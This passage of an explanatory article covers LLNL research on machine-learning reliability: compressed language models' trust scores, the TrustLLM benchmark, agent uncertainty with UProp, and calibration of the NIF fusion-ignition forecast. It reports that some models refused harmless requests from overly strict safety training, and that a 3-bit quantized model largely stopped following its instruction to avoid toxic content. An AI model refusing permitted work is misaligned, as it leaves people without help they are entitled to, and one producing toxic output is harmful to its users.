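To find out why accuracy would stop at 90%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. On average, they classified about 64% of these images correctly. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 images "invalid", meaning the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit, as with a horse that had come to look like something else. Without the invalid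 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%.

The existing benchmark is therefore somewhat unfair to networks, and no network could score 100% on it except by luck. The close match between the human figure and the forecast is weaker evidence, because there were only three raters, all from the same team, and the attack had tailored the images to one network. A better network would face different images, and people might do better or worse on those.

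### Compressed language models

Engineers often compress a large network into a small one because small networks take less computing power to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets the less important weights to zero. LLNL says its earlier work on image networks showed that both methods could affect accuracy and robustness.

The laboratory's computing site presents two papers on large language models from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning under the headline "Can We Trust LLMs?" In one of them, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three models with 13 billion weights each, using two quantization and three pruning methods. They scored the compressed models from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions of trust, such as privacy, toxicity and robustness to altered text. Universities led the work, and the laboratory's internal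 research fund paid for part of it. Three of the 15 authors (James Diffenderfer, Brian Bartoldson and Kailkhura) were on Livermore's staff.

Compression sometimes made a model more robust. Pruning half the weights of Meta's Llama 2 Chat raised its score on deliberately altered text by 2 to 9 points. But the same pruning lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by 13 to 19 points and also reduced most of the other trust scores.

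Quantization did much less damage. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 took less than 3 points off every measure. At 4 bits, Llama 2 Chat lost less than 5 points on any dimension. Its ethics score, which reflects how well it recognizes immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with a quantization method called GPTQ. At 3 bits, GPTQ took about 8 points off general knowledge but about 50 off the toxicity score, so an engineer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the larger loss. The model had largely stopped following the instruction to avoid toxic content. It responded to 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test, while less compressed versions responded to between 10% and 60%.

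A good trust score can also be misleading. In one fairness test, where the model predicted people's incomes from examples, the 8-bit version treated men and women more equally than the original because it refused to answer more than half the questions.

Newer tests support the preference for quantization but not the warning about 3 bits, at least not in general. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has no Livermore authors, found that 3-bit GPTQ lowered the average trust score by 1.6 points for one small Qwen2.5 model and 0.1 for another. Pruning lowered the robustness of Llama 3.1 by 11 to 24 points. However, Lin and colleagues tested only ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, not toxicity, where the 3-bit model of 2024 did worst.

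Average scores also hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Dutta and colleagues in which quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also cites a study of social bias by Hua and colleagues, in which answers the original model was unsure of were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. If that holds more widely, uncertainty estimates could help engineers choose which answers to recheck after compressing a model.

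### Tests of trust and tests of confidence

The other 2024 paper, *TrustLLM* (Sun and colleagues, 2024), came from a much larger project led by Lehigh University, with almost 70 authors. Kailkhura is the only Livermore author the laboratory mentions. The team tested 16 language models on about 30 public datasets. The conference abstract describes principles for eight dimensions of trust but a benchmark for only six. The benchmark leaves out accountability and transparency, which are hard to measure in a large model.

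None of the 16 models met the team's standard for trustworthiness. The best at identifying stereotypes was right only 65% of the time, and some models refused harmless requests because their safety training was too strict. Commercial models generally did better than open ones, but that gap has since narrowed. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that some open models match or beat the leading commercial ones. They also argue that fixed tests can't keep up with new models, and they built a platform that keeps generating new test cases.

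TrustLLM's six dimensions do not include calibration, so a model could do well on all of them and still give no useful sign of which of its answers are wrong. Later Livermore work comes closer to addressing this. For example, Taparia and colleagues (2026) study the sources of a model's uncertainty, and *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps. Two of *UProp*'s six authors, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, were at Livermore.

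An agent's early choices affect its later ones, so measuring the uncertainty of each step separately can miss a lot. Suppose an agent has to find a file and is equally likely to look in folder A or folder B. Once it has picked a folder, its next command is certain. The second step on its own then has no uncertainty, but before the agent starts, nobody can tell which of two commands it will give. For two decisions y₁ and y₂ on a task x, the relation is

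H(y₂|x) = H(y₂|y₁, x) + I(y₂; y₁|x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the earlier decision. In the example, H(y₂|y₁, x) is 0 and I is 1 bit. UProp estimates I by running the task several times and comparing the decisions the model might have made at each step. If those decisions are very different, more uncertainty carries over to the later steps.

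Duan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, on how well their uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration and is 50 for guessing. On tasks in a Linux operating system, the average AUROC was 77.1 for UProp and 74.8 for the best existing method. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, the averages were 62.8 and 59.3, so even UProp often ranked a wrong answer as more certain than a right one.

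The 2024 benchmarks, TrustLLM and *Decoding Compressed Trust*, can still help an engineer choose a model, while UProp is for deciding whether to accept a particular result from it. UProp takes a lot of computation. By default it runs each task ten times, with ten candidate decisions at every step, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause delays in real use.

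## Did the uncertainty estimates hold up in a real experiment?

Unlike a benchmark, which has hundreds or thousands of test cases with known answers, a fusion shot at the National Ignition Facility happens once, with a capsule that has its own defects. In late November 2022, a team at LLNL estimated that the next shot had about a 50% chance of ignition, meaning that it would release more energy than the laser delivered to the target. On December 5, the shot released 3.15 megajoules (MJ) from 2.05 MJ of laser light.

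The forecast relied on a surrogate, a fast approximation of the fusion simulations. LLNL researchers had worked on such surrogates for years, and two of their 2020 papers used calibration in different ways to improve them.

### Calibration and fusion surrogates in 2020

Engineers usually train a surrogate to minimize its squared error, which works best if errors are equally likely in both directions. Learn-by-Calibrating, the method in *Designing Accurate Emulators for Scientific Processes using Calibration-Driven Deep Models*, avoids that assumption by training two networks in turn. Network f predicts a value ŷ, and network g puts an interval around it that may extend further on one side than the other.

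At each step the method picks a confidence level α, such as 90%, and g tries to minimize

L_g = |α − c| + 0.05 Σ (|y − lower| + |upper − y|)

Here y is the true value, "lower" and "upper" are the ends of the interval, and c is the fraction of true values that fall inside their intervals. The first part penalizes the wrong coverage and the second penalizes wide intervals. Without the second part, g could reach 90% coverage by making 90% of the intervals very wide and the rest very narrow.

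Network f then minimizes

L_f = Σ w [max(0, lower − y + 0.05) + max(0, y − upper + 0.05)]

where w gives more weight to examples with wide intervals. Suppose the prediction is 10 and the interval runs from 9 to 12. If the true value is 11, the loss is zero, even though the prediction is off by 1. If the true value is 12.5, the loss before weighting is 0.55, and training moves the prediction up.

One test used about 93,000 runs of HYDRA, the laboratory's code for simulating implosions. The mean squared error was 0.00031 with Learn-by-Calibrating, 0.00062 for a network trained with dropout and 0.001 for an ordinary network. Learn-by-Calibrating had the lowest error on eight of nine datasets. But these results measure how accurate the predictions were, not how often the intervals contained the true value. The finished surrogate doesn't use g, so calibration here was a way to improve the predictions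 and didn't provide error bars.

Anderson and colleagues compressed the output of each HYDRA run, 28 measurements and a set of X-ray images, into 32 numbers, and trained a network to predict those numbers from nine inputs. To get error bars, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which produces a spread of predictions by randomly switching off parts of the network. The width of the spread depends on the fraction of the network that stays on, and no theory gives the right fraction. They therefore trained ten networks, with fractions from 0.90 to 0.99, and compared each network's intervals with simulations held out of training. The network with a fraction of 0.98 was the best calibrated.

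They calibrated the 32 compressed numbers instead of the original outputs because the outputs are closely linked. For example, neutron and X-ray detectors both time the implosion. Separate error bars for the two times may allow an early neutron signal with a late X-ray signal, a combination that no simulation produced. Calibrating the compressed numbers kept the two times consistent.

The error bars also widened where data was scarce. The team had about 1.75 times as many simulations for one range of capsule sizes as for another, and the uncertainty in neutron yield was about half as large in the range with more simulations. Researchers can use the error bars to decide where to run more simulations, which is valuable when the existing set took hundreds of millions of processor-hours.

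All of these checks compared the surrogate with other HYDRA runs, and error bars of this kind don't account for errors in HYDRA itself. The same issue arises with newer methods. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) starts from a fusion surrogate that infers the conditions that produced an X-ray image. Its conformal intervals widen where the surrogate's predictions are less certain, but if the calibration images come from simulations, the guaranteed coverage may not hold for images from a real shot.

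### How the ignition forecast worked

LLNL uses the term cognitive simulation, or CogSim, for combining simulations, experimental data and machine learning in one predictive model. In a 2024 LLNL article, Brian Spears described the basic version, in which researchers train a network on simulations, then retrain part of it on experiments so that it corrects the simulation's errors. Humbird reported in *Data-driven models for improved preshot predictions of ICF experiments at the NIF* (2021) that a model of this type had predicted recent shots "with progressively increasing accuracy".

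The 2022 forecast added a way to estimate how much shots of the same design differ. In August 2021, a shot produced 1.35 MJ from about 1.9 MJ of laser energy, and the laboratory then repeated it several times with varying results. The October 2022 abstract *Understanding Performance Variability in Mega-Joule Class Inertial Confinement Fusion Implosions* describes using these repeats to learn a "global" distribution of shot-to-shot variation.

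Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, set out the method in slides for a workshop in Vienna. The steps were:

1. Run about 30,000 simulations of the capsule with different values of eight inputs, and train a surrogate on them. The inputs describe conditions that can spoil a shot, such as badly timed shock waves, uneven compression, and capsule material mixing into the fuel. The surrogate predicts seven measurements, including neutron yield and temperature.
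2. For each past shot, use Bayesian inference to find which combinations of inputs would explain the measurements. This takes about a million evaluations. A HYDRA run takes hours, so a million runs in sequence would take more than a century, but the surrogate is fast enough.
3. Combine the results for the August 2021 shot and its repeats into one distribution of flaws.
4. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design, at carefully chosen input values, and retrain the surrogate on them. A full set of 30,000 would take too long, because the team may have only two weeks before a shot.
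5. Draw many sets of flaws from the distribution, use the adapted surrogate to predict the yield for each, and count how many exceed the laser energy.

In symbols, with N draws x_i and a surrogate E that predicts the energy released,

P(ignition) ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[E(x_i) > 2.05 MJ]

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. If 500 of 1,000 draws give more than 2.05 MJ, the forecast is 50%.

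A distribution of flaws can be carried over from an old design to a new one, provided the same kinds of flaws occur about as often. The forecast depended on this assumption, since the December design had a thicker capsule wall and more laser energy. Fitting a bell curve to the yields of the repeat shots would have been simpler, but the result would have applied only to the old design.

The distribution was based on little data. A diagram in the slides shows four shots, from August to November 2021. If the distribution is a bell curve over all eight inputs, it has 44 unknown numbers (8 averages, 8 variances and 28 covariances), but four shots with seven measurements each give only 28 values. Experts' prior assumptions must have helped determine the distribution. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* (Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, 2023)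 lists "expert priors" among the parts of the forecast's uncertainty, along with measurement error, design changes and variation between shots.

That list does not include uncertainty in the network's own predictions. The surrogate returns one yield for a given set of flaws, and the spread in the forecast comes from variation in the flaws. The slides don't mention deep ensembles, dropout or Δ-UQ, the laboratory's method for getting error bars from a single network. Rushil Anirudh, who co-invented Δ-UQ, was on the CogSim fusion team, but the ignition shot did not test the method. A similar method might have helped in step 4, since a surrogate adapted with only a few dozen simulations could be wrong in ways that the distribution of flaws doesn't capture.

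Most of the forecast's uncertainty was therefore aleatoric, at least as the team modeled it. Better inputs could reduce some of it. Annie Kritcher, the principal designer, called capsule defects the "main driver" of performance, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. The laboratory uses X-ray scans to find and count these defects, so a forecast that used the actual capsule's scan might have a narrower spread.

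### Which probability came before the shot?

LLNL researchers have published three different pairs of probabilities for the same two designs. The first comes from a graph by Kelli Humbird in LLNL's article on the forecast, the second from the 2023 slides, and the third from the team's August 2025 paper in *Science*.

| Published in | December 2022 design | August 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| LLNL's article | 50.2% | 17.3% |
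| Slides, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| *Science*, August 2025 | 74% | 0.5% |

The forecast made before the shot was about 50%. According to LLNL, the team finished its analysis in late November and, a few days before the experiment, showed senior leaders graphs with a probability "just a shade over 50%". FedScoop reported that the director, Kim Budil, said "better than 50%" at the press conference on December 13, 2022. *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* (2023), by Kruse, Kur and colleagues, gives "approximately a 50% chance". The abstract for an Imperial College London talk, *Predicting fusion ignition*, dates a forecast of around 50% to a week before the shot. These accounts all date from after the event, but they agree, and the earliest came only eight days later.

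The 74% came from a later version of the model. According to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, Humbird said that changes to the model's physics had moved the figure from 50% to 70%. This is a change in the stated probability of one event, though Gizmodo describes it as a gain in accuracy. The slides still had 48% almost a year after the shot, so the team probably made the main changes after that. The new physics may well be better, but the team already knew the result by then, so the 74% is not a forecast.

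The smaller change, from 50.2% to 48%, hardly matters. The drop from 17.3% to 7% for the older design is large enough to suggest that the model had already changed by 2023, though the slides don't explain it.

LLNL's account also mentions a projected yield of two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4 MJ. That range is too high to be the middle of the forecast, since a 50.2% chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ puts the median almost exactly at 2.05 MJ, about one and a half times the record. The higher range may be what the team expected if the capsule ignited. Spears recalled that the actual yield, 3.15 MJ, was in the "right-hand tail" of the forecast's 50% region, which fits a median well below that yield.

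### What a single shot can prove

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For the December shot, which succeeded, a 50% forecast scores 0.25, a 74% forecast about 0.07, and a 99% forecast 0.0001. That doesn't make 99% the right probability. The highest forecast always scores best after a success, so judging models on this shot alone would favor overconfident ones.

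Ignition is only weak evidence that the true chance was 74% rather than 50%, because it is just 1.5 times as likely at the higher figure. Someone who started out thinking the two equally plausible should now put about 60% on the higher one. If the capsule had failed to ignite, the penalty for the 50% forecast would have been the same, 0.25. A notice from LLNL (2025) on the *Science* paper says the model managed to "successfully predict fusion ignition", which is too strong for a forecast that LLNL's earlier article called "essentially a coin flip".

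The forecast deserves some credit because no earlier shot had achieved ignition. A forecaster who gave ignition a 5% chance based on that record would have had a penalty of about 0.90. The model correctly predicted that the new design would be much better than the old one. But the designers also thought it was better, and they had developed it by traditional methods. FedScoop reports that the laboratory used machine learning on this shot only for prediction.

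Testing calibration takes many more shots. If a model gives each of ten shots a 50% chance of ignition and is right, between three and seven will ignite about 89% of the time. But if the true chance is 74%, the number will still fall in that range about half the time. According to the slides, the facility carries out about ten full-scale shots with fusion fuel a year, of various designs. Yields provide more information than a count of ignitions, since one can check how many fall inside the forecast's intervals, but that also takes many shots.

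Humbird also said in LLNL's article that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". She hoped to repeat the exercise on the next several experiments in 2023.

### Forecasts for later shots

The team went on to forecast later shots. In slides from November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues write that further shots with the 2.05 MJ design "validated the predictions", and they plot the results against the region to which the model assigned a 50% probability. In the abstract for the same talk, they write more cautiously that the later experiments "begin to form a validation set". If the model is calibrated, about half the shots should fall inside the 50% region, so if every shot landed inside, it would be a sign that the region was too wide.

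The slides also contain forecasts for three designs that nobody had yet tested:

| Design | Chance of ignition | Middle half of predicted yields |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 2.8–7.3 MJ |
| B | 93% | 6.0–9.9 MJ |
| C | 74% | 1.9–8.6 MJ |

These forecasts are specific enough for later shots to contradict. But the slides don't match the letters to named designs, and together the three ranges cover everything from 1.9 to 9.9 MJ. The notable yields that LLNL has since reported all fall within that span: 5.2 MJ in February 2024, 8.6 MJ in April 2025, 2.4 MJ in June 2025 and 3.6 MJ in October 2025. Without knowing which design each shot used and what the model predicted for it, one can't tell whether the forecasts were right.

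*Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments* (Humbird, 2024) describes the first forecasts to test whether the model can extrapolate from shots at 1.9 MJ of laser energy to shots at 2.2 MJ. This test is harder than the one in 2022 because the laser energy is further from the energies in the model's data. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees the laboratory, the facility had achieved ignition eight times by April 2025. That count doesn't measure the forecasts' accuracy because it leaves out the failed attempts and the probability given to each shot. As of late 2026, no public record appears to list the later forecasts next to their outcomes.

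The results support the model's central assumption that shots of the same design vary a lot. The record shot of April 2025 produced 8.6 MJ with a design that had earlier produced about 5 MJ. LLNL attributes the increase to a better target and better laser delivery. Such differences also show the risk of assuming that new shots will have the same flaws as old ones. If capsules improve, a forecast that uses a distribution learned from poorer ones will be too pessimistic.

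Reliable forecasts matter more now that the laboratory uses ignition to run other experiments. The shot in October 2025 exposed weapons-grade plutonium, including a sample from a newly made W87-1 part, to an intense burst of neutrons. A much lower yield than expected could spoil such an experiment.

The forecasts have also begun to influence the designs. In a project called IceCap, an optimizer running on El Capitan uses the CogSim models of variation to search for capsules that give high yields despite the usual flaws, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Harnessing exascale and machine learning to advance fusion energy science* (2025). This is a good use of the uncertainty estimates, but it also makes errors in them matter more. Suppose ten designs each have a true 60% chance of ignition, and the model's estimates range from 50% to 70% and average 60%. The optimizer picks the design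 rated at 70%, so the forecast for the actual shot is ten percentage points too high.
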